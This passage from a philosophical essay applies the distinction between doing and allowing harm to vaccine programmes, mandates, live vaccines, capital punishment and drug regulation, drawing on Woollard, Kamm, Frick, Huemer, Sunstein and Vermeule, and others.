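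Woollard's distinction between doing and allowing harm is also open to dispute, because it depends partly on ownership. If Bob drives his own car out of the boulder's path, he merely allows the boulder to hit Victor, but if he drives Victor's car away, he does harm. In *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, Blair (2015) finds Woollard's argument about belonging convincing but questions her claim that a lack of something, such as oxygen, can be part of a harmful sequence if people would not normally expect that lack. Blair imagines a war in which bombs often remove the oxygen from the air. Since nobody would find this surprising, someone who set off such a bomb would seem, on Woollard's account, only to allow people to suffocate.

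Woollard does not think the protection is absolute. Your car still belongs to you even if you have to drive a heart attack victim to hospital in it and doing so seriously damages it, and your garden still belongs to you even if the council may dig it up to maintain public utilities. But the protection must have some force when lives are at stake, or it would exist in little more than name. Her argument therefore supports a harm weight above 1 but doesn't show how large it should be.

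### What the victim would have had anyway

Kamm defends the doctrine by comparing what people lose. Someone you kill usually loses life they would have had without you, while someone you let die loses only life they would have had with your help. The alternative to letting them die is that someone interferes with you by making you help. Kamm assumes that people have a stronger claim against you to what they have independently of your efforts, so killing is usually harder to justify.

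The first part of this fits the vaccine closely. Almost all the five children would have lived if the ministry had done nothing, while the ten can live only with its help. Kamm also thinks a killing can be morally equivalent to letting someone die if it has the same features as letting die. A vaccine that killed only children whom the disease would have killed anyway may come close to such a case.

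The second part fits the vaccine case less well. Someone who refuses to rescue a stranger may be protecting their own life, body or savings, but officials who decline a vaccine are usually not protecting anything of their own. The ten children may therefore have a stronger claim against the ministry than a stranger has against a passer-by, even if it is still weaker than the five children's claim.

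### Responsibility for one's own conduct

Samuel Scheffler tries to defend some distinction between doing and allowing without saying exactly where it lies. He argues that people who hold themselves to any moral standard must regulate their own conduct. Since regulating conduct is something they do, they must accept a special responsibility for what they do. They must also see their actions as more than a means to the best outcome. For example, whether someone deserves blame does not depend on whether blaming them would have good effects. Scheffler concludes that moral requirements must distinguish between what people do and what they merely allow.

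Woollard, in *Double effect, doing and allowing, and the relaxed nonconsequentialist*, likewise argues that anyone who rejects consequentialism needs the doctrine or a replacement. They have to distinguish respecting a value from promoting it even to state a nonconsequentialist theory. For instance, a person who respects life might refuse to kill, while one who promotes it would try to minimise deaths.

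Scheffler's argument provides less support for a large harm weight. Officials who decline a vaccine are also regulating their conduct, and they are responsible for that decision. He may be right that responsible people need to distinguish what they do from everything else that happens, but this does not show that a death they cause should count twice as much as one they knowingly fail to prevent.

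### Why the doctrine need not forbid every killing

A doctrine that makes killing harder to justify than letting die can still permit some killings. In the trolley case, Judith Jarvis Thomson changed Foot's tram example so that a bystander, rather than the driver, can turn the runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. Many people think the bystander may turn it, although that means killing one person instead of allowing five to die. Bennett and, later, Derek Parfit used the case against the doctrine. Kamm replies with a case in which there are five people on each track. If killing and letting die were morally equal, it would not matter whether the bystander turned the trolley, but turning it clearly seems wrong. The distinction can therefore matter even if it can be outweighed when enough lives are at stake.

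A harm weight that explained these judgments would have to be above 1 when there are five people on each track, and below 5 when turning the trolley kills only one. But most people also think that a surgeon may not kill one healthy person to give their organs to five patients, which would require a weight of at least 5. No single number fits all three judgments, so the right weight, if there is one, may depend on how the death happens. The vaccine resembles the trolley in that the ten children's survival does not depend on the five dying. But the ministry would be introducing a new danger, whereas the bystander redirects an existing one. Thomson herself later decided that the bystander may not turn the trolley, so the upper limit of 5 is also open to dispute.

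### Justification and blame

Quinn distinguishes how hard an act is to justify from how much blame it deserves, which changes what the bathtub cases can show. The doctrine concerns what could justify a death, such as the burden of preventing it or the number of people saved. Jones could easily have saved the child but let him drown for money. Nothing justifies that, so he can be as blameworthy as Smith even if letting someone die is often easier to justify than killing.

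The same distinction matters when people judge officials. Suppose the correct harm weight is 3. An official who approves the ministry's vaccine then makes the wrong choice, because preventing ten deaths does not justify causing five. But the official wanted to save children and expected five fewer to die. In another country, a vaccine would prevent ten deaths and cause one, so approving it is justified even at that weight. The official there refuses it to protect their own career, and nine more children die than if everyone had received it. By Quinn's standard of motive and expected harm, the second official deserves far more blame, despite causing no deaths in the narrow sense.

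An inquiry that looked only at who had caused deaths would reach the opposite verdict, because it would find five victims in the first country and none in the second. A fair inquiry would have to ask what each official knew, what they expected to happen under each option and why they chose as they did. Careful officials could disagree about whether the correct harm weight is 1.5 or 3, so choosing the wrong one would not by itself show carelessness or bad faith.

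"We only let them die" is therefore a poor defence on its own, even if the doctrine is true. According to Blair, Woollard thinks people must make substantial sacrifices to save strangers in emergencies that personally involve them, and smaller, regular contributions to people in continuing need. The permission to allow harm is strongest when preventing it would require a great sacrifice from the agent. An official who risks only criticism by preventing it has much less of an excuse, and a government with a duty to protect people may have even less.

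Officials may also have stronger duties once an intervention has begun. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which someone has poisoned a teapot and can still warn the person who will drink from it. Nathan Hanna argues that the poisoner must give the warning even if they could use the time to save five other people from drowning. Yet the poisoner may not run over an innocent person to deliver the warning. Failing to warn therefore seems harder to justify than ordinary letting die, but easier to justify than killing. A health official who learns that clinics have received a contaminated batch of vaccine is in a similar position, although the official did not intend any harm. If the official does not recall the batch, the ministry will have failed to save the children who die and will also have supplied the doses that killed them.

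## Does the moral difference survive when everyone shares a small risk?

In many cases that support the doctrine of doing and allowing, one person dies so that others can live. The rescuer who pushes a boulder onto Charlie, for instance, saves two other men. But the ministry's vaccine protects the same children it puts at risk. It cuts each child's risk of death from 10 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, although 10,000 doses will almost certainly kill at least one child.

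We can judge such a programme ex ante, by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, or ex post, by what happens to each person. Every child gains ex ante, but ex post the vaccine kills about five children, almost none of whom turned out to need it. Both descriptions are true, so the dispute is about which one the ministry has to justify.

### One child at a time

Much of this dispute takes place within contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory that an action is right only if one can justify it to every individual. Contractualists compare the strongest complaint any one person would have under each option and do not add up weaker complaints. They would therefore save one person from a fatal illness rather than spare any number of people a mild headache. It is less clear what they should do when nobody knows who will be harmed.

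Johann Frick, in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015), argues that they should judge ex ante. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's main example before criticising it. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

- The paralysing vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
- The unreliable vaccine gives every child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of dying because it fails to work.
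- The selective vaccine fully protects 999,000 children but does nothing for 1,000 known children with a particular gene.

Frick would choose the unreliable vaccine over the paralysing one, but the paralysing vaccine over the selective one. The unreliable and selective vaccines would each leave about 1,000 children to die. But with the unreliable vaccine, no child can complain of more than a 0.1% risk, whereas with the selective vaccine, officials could name the children they were abandoning. An ex post contractualist would choose the paralysing vaccine over either, because otherwise some child is almost certain to die, and that child would have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg.

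Frick first imagines that only one child, Ann, is ill. Her life is worth 10 in full health, 8 with a paralysed leg and 0 if she dies. The paralysing vaccine gives her 8 and the unreliable one gives her 9.99 on average, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the unreliable one. The same is true of every other child, and Frick sees no reason to treat a million such children differently from one. If a child then dies, officials can truthfully tell the parents that the unreliable vaccine was the best choice for that child, given what was known at the time.

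The argument still seems to apply to the ministry's vaccine, which itself kills, although in Frick's example the virus causes every death. If Ann were the only child in the country, a guardian who wanted her to live would choose the vaccine, because it is half as dangerous to her as the disease. She would lose as much by dying from the vaccine as from the disease, and nobody would be using her to save anyone else. Quinn's concern that other people might treat her body as common property therefore gives her no reason to refuse.

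Ex post judgment has awkward results when combined with the doctrine of doing and allowing. If a child killed by the vaccine has a stronger complaint than a child who dies of the disease, and only the strongest complaint counts, the ministry must not vaccinate, even if the vaccine would prevent 1,000 deaths for each one it caused. An ex post contractualist can avoid this by treating the two complaints as equal and using the number of deaths to break the tie, as Scanlon does, but that gives up the doctrine in this case.

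### The victim whom someone could have identified

Rüger doubts that it should matter whether officials know who will die. Suppose they test all the children for the gene that makes the selective vaccine fail, but a computer breaks down and loses the names. The same 1,000 children are still certain to die. But as far as anyone knows, each child now has only a 0.1% risk, so Frick would have to accept a vaccine that he would reject if the computer had worked.

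In a second example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose where he shoots. He can shoot at the one box made of ordinary glass and kill the person inside, or at the other 25, made of heavy glass, and permanently disfigure the people in them. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists would tell you to save her, because her complaint is much stronger than anyone else's.

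If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Suppose that life with the disfigurement is worth 9.5 out of 10. Each hostage's expected value is then 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Ex ante contractualists must therefore let him kill the person in the ordinary box, although only the visibility of the hostages has changed. With 19 heavy boxes instead of 25, the answer would be the opposite. Rüger objects that this makes whether someone dies depend on how many others would suffer minor injuries, the kind of adding up that contractualists wanted to avoid.

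This is a serious objection to a vaccine that kills a few people to spare many others a mild illness, but less so to the ministry's vaccine, which prevents deaths. Yet people accept small risks of death for small benefits in their own lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of cycling to a shop instead of walking, which may be slightly more dangerous but saves half an hour. A theory that never allowed such risks would forbid many things that people choose for themselves.

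The shared-risk defence still requires officials to make a reasonable effort to find out who is in danger. Suppose the five children in every 10,000 whom the ministry's vaccine kills all have a rare gene. At $20 a test, screening 10,000 children would cost $200,000, or $40,000 for each death prevented. A ministry that refused to pay could hardly tell the five families that it had done its best for their children. At $2,000 a test, preventing each death would cost $4 million, and refusing would be easier to defend. Frick likewise thinks officials may give a vaccine without an expensive test, because there are justifiable limits on what they must spend to learn more about each child.

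*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints only for objective risk, meaning real chance in the world rather than ignorance about who the victim is. This would protect the person in the opaque box, whose position is already fixed. But the verdict on a vaccine would then depend on biology that the ministry may not understand when it has to decide. If a gene determines which five children die, each of them has an objective risk of 100%. If the deaths depend on chance events after the injection, every child has a risk of 0.05%. Rüger also doubts that such objective chances exist.

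Judging ex ante can also give too much priority to people in immediate danger. In another of Frick's examples, a mining company can rescue a trapped miner, Jones, or spend the money reducing each of 100 other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. The safety work would prevent two deaths on average, but Frick would save Jones because no other miner has so much at stake. With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would prevent 20 deaths on average, and Frick accepts that some number of expected deaths must outweigh Jones's claim. He concludes that contractualists sometimes also need to consider the total loss of life.

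Another objection is that judging ex ante could justify almost any killing that saves more lives. According to *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, a blog essay, everyone would benefit in expectation if you committed now to doing whatever saves the most lives, even if that means killing. In the transplant case, a surgeon could kill one healthy person and give their organs to five patients. If the six people agreed to this before learning which of them would be healthy, each person's chance of survival would rise from 1 in 6 to 5 in 6.

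One answer is to judge people's prospects when someone acts, not when they might have agreed to a policy. When the surgeon picks up the knife, the operation can only harm the healthy person, whereas the vaccine still improves the child's prospects when the nurse injects it. This answer rules out the surgery but not shooting at the opaque box, so knowledge of the victim's identity remains a problem for Frick's view.

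### From a ban on killing to a rule about risk

People who think it is wrong to kill one person to save several others still have to decide how to treat actions that only risk killing someone. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers absolute bans, which no benefit can outweigh. Such a ban forbids nearly everything if it covers every action with any chance of breaking it, but almost never applies if it covers only actions that are certain to break it, because hardly anything is certain. A natural compromise is a threshold, such as a ban on any action with more than a 0.1% chance of killing an innocent person.

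Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, showed that acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop them only by shooting them. You believe you may shoot a skier who is trying to kill people but not one who is unaware of the danger. Suppose you may shoot only if the chance of shooting an unaware skier is below 5%, and each skier has an independent 4% chance of being unaware. You may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is unaware is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so you may not shoot both.

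You could judge each shot separately, but then two bullets would be allowed while a single bullet that could hit both skiers would be forbidden, which seems odd. The same problem would arise in a vaccination clinic. With a threshold of 0.1%, a nurse could give the ministry's vaccine to two children, since the chance of killing at least one would be just under 0.1%. The nurse could not give a third dose, because that would raise the chance to about 0.15%.

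Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch responded that the threshold should apply to each potential victim separately. This would solve the nurse's problem, because no child's risk exceeds 0.05% however many other children receive the vaccine. But if each child needed three doses, each with an independent 0.05% risk, any single dose would be acceptable but giving a child all three would not.

A risk threshold for each person can also favour the more destructive option. In Huemer's example, a soldier can end a war by shooting one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. The soldier can also end it by letting a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroying that city with a nuclear missile, which would kill a million innocent people. With a threshold of 10%, the soldier may not shoot the man but may launch the missile, because each resident of the ten cities has only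 a 10% chance of being killed.

A threshold of 0.1% is also hard to justify over one of 0.2%. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney derives a threshold from stochastic dominance, the principle that people should not choose an option if another is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. In the simplest cases, this rules out an action once it is at least 50% likely to break an absolute ban. Tarsney regards this as a minimum, to which people can add stricter rules. But a 50% limit would protect very few patients.

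Tarsney also describes how accepting small risks can lead by steps to accepting certain deaths. If someone may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others, then it seems that a thousand people may each do the same, and that one person may do it a thousand times or press one button that has the same effect. The button has a 99.996% chance of killing somebody and kills ten people on average. It is then hard to see why it would be wrong to press a button that was certain to kill exactly ten, or why it should matter if the person pressing it knew their names. Someone with a harm weight below 1,000 can accept this conclusion, since the button saves 10,000 people, but someone who believes in an absolute ban cannot. The vaccine also differs from the button because the people it puts at risk are the people it protects.

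Huemer proposes a simpler approach, which is to scale the reason against killing by its probability. If the reason against an act that is certain to kill has weight W, the reason against an act with probability p of killing should have weight p × W. This avoids the problem of the skiers, because doubling the number of identical, independent choices doubles both the risks and the benefits. With any harm weight above 2, however, the ministry would still refuse to give its vaccine. The rule is meant to protect children from the ministry, but every child would then face twice the risk they would face with the vaccine.

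Scaling the weight of a harm by its probability does not help much if that weight stays enormous. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a version in which all the lives an action might save are worth at most 100 points, while killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000. Someone could then accept up to a 10% risk of killing one person if enough other lives were at stake. But if each killing subtracts 1,000 points, a programme expected to kill five children subtracts 5,000, and the lives it saves can never justify it.

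A third possibility is a rule against making anyone's prospects worse. This allows the ministry's vaccine, whether it gives one dose or a million, because each dose improves the prospects of the child who receives it. But the rule is far too strict to be a complete guide. It would forbid driving a friend to the airport, because the drive slightly increases the danger to pedestrians who gain nothing from the trip. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, similarly argues that the contractualist principles that really avoid adding up harms would rule out all action if people applied them to ordinary risky conduct.

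The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a more permissive version, in which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The pedestrian, for example, may also travel by car, receive deliveries and need ambulances. This version allows the risks that ordinary life involves, but people can still disagree about which risks belong to the same system and how fairly the system shares them.

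The last two rules work better together than separately. If an intervention improves everyone's prospects, there is little reason to give the deaths it causes extra weight. If it makes some people's prospects worse for the sake of others, the extra weight should apply to the added risk, scaled by its probability. The combined rule doesn't settle how large the weight should be. It would also have to require officials to look for identifiable victims, since otherwise they could make a vaccine acceptable by avoiding information about whom it would harm.

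### The paralysis argument

Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that the doctrine of doing and allowing has an absurd implication when we consider the distant effects of ordinary actions. A trip to the shops slightly delays other people, which can affect when couples conceive and therefore who is born. The people born as a result will cause some deaths and prevent others. Over a long enough period, the trip may cause many deaths that would not have happened if you had stayed at home.

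If deaths caused and deaths prevented count equally, these unknown effects may balance out. But if the trip will cause 100 distant deaths and prevent 100 others, a harm weight of 2 makes the deaths it causes count as 200, and the trip seems much worse than staying at home. The same is true of almost anything you might do, so by this reasoning, known as the paralysis argument, you should apparently do as little as possible.

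Charlotte Unruh replied in 2023 by appealing to ex ante risk. The trip may cause deaths, but as far as anyone can tell, it does not make any particular person more likely to die than if you had stayed at home. If the strong reason against doing harm applies only to actions that increase a particular person's ex ante risk, it does not forbid the trip. It still forbids pushing a boulder onto Charlie, because that raises his risk from nothing to near certainty.

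The reply depends on treating unknown harms and unknown benefits as equally likely, and philosophers disagree about when this is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of picking up a pen with your left or right hand, when one of them will eventually lead to more typhoons. Since you have no evidence about which, it seems reasonable to ignore the typhoons. James Lenman doubts that any general principle justifies this. Hilary Greaves thinks it is reasonable when the evidence is the same on both sides, but not when each side has different evidence that nobody knows how to weigh.

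The ministry has better evidence about its vaccine than a shopper has about typhoons, since it can estimate how many deaths the injection will cause and how many it will prevent. Unruh's reply therefore supports the vaccine because each child's overall risk falls, not because nobody knows what the vaccine will do. The reply offers much less support when officials know that one group will bear the risk and another will get most of the benefit.

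### People vaccinated mainly to protect others

The young adults in the earlier example are one such group. The vaccine doubles their own risk of death over six months, from 0.5 to 1 in 100,000, but every 100,000 vaccinations prevent two deaths among other people.

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose identified a related problem in preventive medicine and called it the prevention paradox. *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John, 2014) describes it as a conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. John finds that ex ante contractualism fits people's intuitions in many such cases but may not fit all.

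An adult who understands the figures can agree to take a small risk for other people, as a living kidney donor does. That consent is a good answer to the complaint that officials used the person's body for someone else's benefit, but only if the person knows what they are agreeing to. If officials tell young adults that the vaccine will make them safer, those who accept it on that basis have not agreed to take a risk for other people.

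The programme may also benefit the young adults over a lifetime. If every generation accepts the vaccine when young, each person takes an extra risk of 0.5 in 100,000 and may later be protected by younger people's vaccination. This fits Hansson's idea of a fair system. The same reasoning would not apply to a single epidemic that never returned, since the young adults would receive no later protection in return.

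Without consent or a lifetime benefit, whether the programme is acceptable depends on the harm weight. The programme prevents 2.5 deaths for each one it causes. If the weight applies only to the young adults' added risk, the programme saves four other people for each death it adds among the young adults. Someone with a harm weight of 3 would reject the programme at a ratio of 2.5 but accept it at a ratio of 4.

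### Children who cannot consent

Doctors often treat children who are too young to agree to treatment. Giving a child the ministry's vaccine is justified because it improves that child's own chance of living. The parents' permission matters because they are responsible for judging the child's interests and usually know the child best, but it does not make a dangerous treatment good.

Parents and doctors may want to be especially cautious on a child's behalf. Luc Bovens argues that it can be reasonable to take fewer risks for someone else than for oneself. Caution is a good reason to prefer Frick's paralysing vaccine to the unreliable one, since the paralysing vaccine avoids the worst outcome, but it is not a reason to refuse the ministry's vaccine, because death is the worst outcome either way and the vaccine makes it less likely. D'Alembert's concern about immediate deaths could still matter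 if the disease would not arrive for many years.

The justification is weaker if children receive a vaccine mainly to protect their grandparents. Parents can volunteer to take a risk themselves, but they may not have the authority to volunteer their child. They do expose children to tiny risks for other people's benefit, for instance by driving them to visit a sick relative. A child may also benefit from having living grandparents, open schools and protection from non-fatal illness. These benefits might justify a very small added risk, but officials should count them honestly and not assume that what benefits the public also benefits the child.

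### When vaccination is compulsory

If the law requires vaccination, the government can no longer rely on consent. The vaccine may still improve a person's prospects, but competent adults can normally refuse medical treatment that would be good for them. On Quinn's account, this is part of what it means for their bodies to belong to them. An adult's own benefit is therefore a weak reason to force them to be vaccinated, though it is a good reason to recommend the vaccine.

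The better argument for a mandate is that unvaccinated people can infect others. In the example, a young adult who refuses the vaccine avoids a net risk of 0.5 in 100,000 but exposes other people to a risk of 2 in 100,000. Someone who passes on an infection may be doing harm rather than merely allowing it, so the government is not simply asking that person to rescue strangers. This argument would no longer apply if the vaccine stopped preventing infection, even if the vaccine still protected the people who received it.

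Older people gain the most from the vaccine, but their own safety is a poor reason to mandate it for them. Young adults protect others by getting vaccinated but take on a net risk, so a mandate for them needs more justification than the claim that everyone is safer. Officials should first show that voluntary vaccination, or vaccinating older people instead, would not work nearly as well.

The penalty for refusing also matters. A nurse who has to choose between a vaccine and a different job has lost something important but still has some say over the injection, unlike someone vaccinated by force. Arguments about average risk don't apply to a person with a known allergy that makes the vaccine unusually dangerous. The government can identify that person in advance and should grant an exemption.

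A justified vaccine mandate may still leave the government with obligations to the people it harms. *Duty and Doubt*, which develops a decision theory for people who reject consequentialism, includes the idea that a permissible action can wrong someone and require an apology or reparation. That idea is especially plausible when someone who did not want the vaccine had it because the law required it, and died from it.

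### Bystanders infected by a live vaccine

Some vaccines contain a weakened live virus that can spread to other people. The oral polio vaccine is the best-known example, and in rare cases its virus paralyses someone who never received a dose. A vaccinated child's parents may have agreed to the risk for their child, but they cannot agree to it for a neighbour.

The shared-risk defence can still work if the programme also makes the unvaccinated neighbour safer. Suppose the neighbour's risk of paralysis from the natural virus would be 10 in 10,000 if nobody were vaccinated. If vaccinating others reduces that risk to 2 in 10,000 and the vaccine virus adds 0.1 in 10,000, the neighbour's total risk falls from 10 to 2.1 in 10,000. The neighbour consented to neither virus, and the programme greatly reduces the combined risk.

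This defence weakens as the disease disappears. If stopping the live vaccine would leave the neighbour with a risk of only 0.05 in 10,000 from the natural virus, a vaccine that adds a risk of 0.1 in 10,000 makes the neighbour less safe, even if it removes the natural risk entirely. Officials might still continue using it to stop the disease from returning elsewhere, but they would then be putting the neighbour at risk for other people's benefit. A harm weight above 1 would apply to that added risk, and they would also have to explain why they could not use a vaccine that does not spread. If such a vaccine protects people equally well and the country can afford it, the live vaccine's past success does not justify the risk to the neighbour now.

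## Can governments claim that they only allowed deaths?

A ministry that keeps using a live vaccine and one that withdraws it have both chosen a policy for a whole population. Some legal scholars think a government therefore cannot claim that it only allowed deaths. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005), the American law professors Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued that governments always choose between policies, so the distinction between acts and omissions does not excuse them. They used the death penalty as their example but thought the argument also applied to regulation in general.

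### Choosing between two packages of policies

Suppose a government can choose between two packages of measures against murder. Package A contains prison sentences, including life without parole, and programmes to stop released prisoners from reoffending. Package B adds the death penalty and leads to fewer murders. According to Sunstein and Vermeule, a government that chooses A acts just as much as one that chooses B, even if it only leaves old laws in place. Some policy on murder will be in force either way.

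They compare this with an absolute monarch who has written all the laws on homicide and self-defence. When her subjects kill one another, she can't claim a private person's freedom not to get involved, because her laws already affect how often people kill. Similarly, a court that rejects a homeowner's claim against a polluting factory gives the factory a right to pollute.

Sunstein and Vermeule also argue that even if the distinction makes sense for a government, the reasons for judging individuals less harshly for omissions apply poorly to governments. One reason is that a general duty to help others would restrict people's freedom, but officials lose no personal freedom when citizens ask them to prevent deaths as part of their job. Another is that people who harm others usually show a worse character than people who fail to help, but this has little to do with whether a policy is good.

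The argument shows that "we did nothing" is a poor defence for a government, but it doesn't show that the harm weight is 1. The legal scholar Youngjae Lee points out in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State* (2011) that defenders of the doctrine of doing and allowing don't usually rely on the distinction between action and inaction. Choosing package A is an act, but a murderer still does the killing, so the government may only have allowed it.

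Lee also thinks the argument has implausible implications. The US Congress repealed federal speed limits in 1995, and one study attributed 12,545 road deaths over the next decade to the repeal. If a government kills people whenever its policy leads to deaths, Congress killed all of those people, and governments might have to impose absurdly low speed limits. Sunstein and Vermeule could reply that low limits have other drawbacks. They accept that a government may build a road even if some construction workers will predictably die, provided the benefits are large enough. But that reply requires weighing deaths against other things, so calling every policy an act does not show which policy is right.

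### Does the death penalty save lives?

Sunstein and Vermeule relied on a study of 3,054 American counties from 1977 to 1996, which estimated that each execution prevented 18 murders on average. Other studies estimated 14, five or three. Sunstein and Vermeule acknowledged that these findings might be wrong, but assumed a substantial deterrent effect to examine the moral question.

If the figure of 18 were right, a government would need a harm weight of at least 18 to reject the death penalty because executions cause deaths. Sunstein and Vermeule thought a figure this high would persuade many people who normally oppose killing whatever its results, since most philosophers who hold that view make an exception when enough lives are at stake.

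The evidence for the figure soon looked much weaker. *Death penalty deterrence* (Nyhan, 2006) reports that when the economists John Donohue and Justin Wolfers reanalysed the study, they found a plausible range from 119 lives saved per execution to 82 lost. In *A Death Penalty Puzzle*, a 2008 newspaper article, Sunstein and Wolfers agreed that the data did not establish a deterrent effect, but added that this lack of evidence did not rule one out.

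The National Research Council's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012) concluded that existing studies could not show whether the death penalty reduced murders, increased them or had no effect. None of them accounted for how severely states punished murderers they did not execute. Many also assumed that potential murderers knew the actual risk of execution, which even researchers find hard to calculate. States had executed only 15% of the people they had sentenced to death since 1976.

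Later research has not supported the premise that the death penalty deters homicide. *Estimating the effect of death penalty moratoriums on homicide rates* examined four states that had suspended executions and found small falls in homicide that could have been due to chance. A March 2026 review by the Death Penalty Information Center found no credible evidence of deterrence, according to Davis Vanguard's *Death Penalty Ineffective in Reducing Homicide Rates, Study Finds* (2026).

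Sunstein and Vermeule's argument therefore gives governments no reason to execute anyone unless better evidence appears. But their claim about government responsibility does not depend on deterrence. It may matter more for vaccines, because researchers can often measure how many deaths a vaccine prevents and how many it causes.

### Killing on purpose

In *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required* (2005), the law professor Carol Steiker accepted that governments have special moral duties but denied that executions are equivalent to murders that the state fails to deter. The state kills on purpose when it executes someone. It may foresee that some people will commit murder under a more lenient law, but it does not aim at those deaths.

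Steiker gives the example of a mother who fails to protect her child from a boyfriend who murders the child. The mother had a duty to act, so she can't excuse herself by calling her failure an omission. But which crime she committed still depends on her state of mind. She is guilty of negligent homicide if she should have known of the danger, manslaughter if she knowingly ignored a substantial risk, second-degree murder if she was practically certain the child would die, and first-degree murder only if she wanted the child to die.

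Steiker also objects that an execution is a punishment, and a punishment can be unjust in ways that other killings are not, for instance by being out of proportion to the crime. She thinks Sunstein and Vermeule's reasoning could not rule out more brutal punishments, or harming a murderer's innocent relatives, if these deterred enough murders. *Killing in Good Conscience* similarly argues that their logic would justify other injustices by the state.

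These are strong objections to the argument about executions, but they hardly affect the vaccine case. The ministry is not punishing anyone. Its state of mind on Steiker's scale is also the same whether or not it vaccinates, because it foresees deaths either way and wants none of them.

Even where intentions differ, Lee doubts that this settles the question. He imagines that only 20 Picasso paintings survive. A thief has 19 of them and plans to take them out on a yacht in a storm, but will return them if the owner destroys the twentieth. Destroying a painting on purpose is worse than losing one through carelessness, but the owner might still be right to destroy one to protect 19. To rule out executions that save lives, Steiker would need to show that purposeful killing is wrong even when it prevents more deaths, not just that it is worse than other killing.

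### Can a state intend a death?

In *Intending, Foreseeing, and the State* (2007), the philosopher David Enoch doubts that the difference between intending harm and merely foreseeing it matters in itself for anyone, and argues that the reasons to reject the distinction are especially strong for states.

One difficulty is what it means for a state to intend something. Voters, legislators, civil servants and judges may all help to produce a policy, each for different reasons. Whether a state can have intentions depends partly on one's theory of the mind. A state might qualify if having an intention only requires making decisions in an organised way, but presumably not if it requires conscious experience. Enoch suspects that people often decide first that a state is responsible for some harm and only then say that it intended the harm. If so, the claim about intention rests on the moral judgment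 and cannot be used to support it.

Suppose an official knows how many people will die under each plan and then asks, "but how many of them will be killed by me?" Enoch thinks this question is somewhat inappropriate for anyone, and particularly for someone acting for the state.

The example is most convincing against officials who want to avoid personal guilt. It is less convincing if the reason not to kill is that the victim has rights, as Quinn and Woollard think. Enoch agrees that it is proper to ask whether a plan would violate anyone's rights, but says that defenders of the distinction must then explain why people have a right against one kind of death and not another.

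His main conclusion is about intention, so it does not show that doing harm and allowing harm are equivalent for governments. But he rejects Scheffler's defence of the distinction between doing and allowing harm when it is applied to states, arguing that we do not need to hold states responsible in the way we hold one another responsible.

### The duty to protect citizens

Lee argues that a duty to protect people makes the difference between doing and allowing harm less important. He imagines a wartime prison camp where a guard tells a prisoner, Sophie, to shoot another prisoner, Bruno. If she does, the guard will free five children who may well die if they stay in the camp. If the children are strangers, the ban on killing may be enough reason for her to refuse, but if they are her own, she breaks a duty whether she shoots or refuses. Lee thinks the case for killing Bruno is even stronger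 if Bruno murdered her husband and never stood trial.

But Lee does not think a duty to protect always justifies killing. A father may not kill an innocent person to get organs for his five children, although he has a strong duty to keep them alive. The duty reduces the moral difference between doing and allowing harm but does not eliminate it.

A duty to protect people can greatly reduce a harm weight. Suppose causing a death counts three times as much as failing to save a stranger, and failing to save someone under one's protection counts twice as much as failing to save a stranger. A protector's harm weight is then 1.5 instead of 3. The ministry's vaccine prevents two deaths for each one it causes, so the ministry should refuse it if its harm weight is 3 but use it if its harm weight is 1.5.

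A critic might reply that the ministry also has a duty to protect the five children whom the vaccine kills, so the duty should count equally on both sides. Lee would probably disagree. His analogy is a person who owes you money and steals from you. The theft breaks the duty not to steal, but it is not also a failure to repay the debt. Similarly, the duty not to kill a child does not become stronger just because you must also protect that child from other dangers. Lee allows that killing someone in your care may be worse for other reasons, such as their vulnerability. If so, the harm weight would fall by less than in the example.

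### Is approving a drug an act or an omission?

A ministry that runs a vaccination programme buys the doses and pays the nurses who inject them. A drug regulator is less directly involved, because a company makes and sells the drug, doctors prescribe it and patients choose to take it. Enoch mentions that a committee deciding about a drug lets someone else administer it, and suggests that this may make the distinction between doing and allowing hard to apply to policy.

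Suppose a new drug prevents ten deaths and causes five among every 10,000 patients who take it. With no regulator, the company would sell the drug and patients would buy it. Compared with that baseline, an agency that approves the drug only allows the five deaths, because it lets people do what they would have done anyway. If the agency refuses approval, it seems to cause the ten deaths, because it uses the threat of legal penalties to keep willing patients from a treatment.

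The labels change if the baseline is current law, under which nobody may sell a new drug without a licence. Refusing a licence leaves the company's position unchanged, so the agency only allows the disease to kill ten people. Granting one changes what the company may do, so the agency helps cause the five deaths from the drug.

The table shows how much each option counts against the agency if we use a harm weight of 3 and treat helping to cause a death as causing it.

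| Baseline | Approve | Refuse | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulator | 5 allowed deaths, counted as 5 | 10 caused deaths, counted as 30 | Approve |
| No sale without a licence | 5 caused deaths, counted as 15 | 10 allowed deaths, counted as 10 | Refuse |

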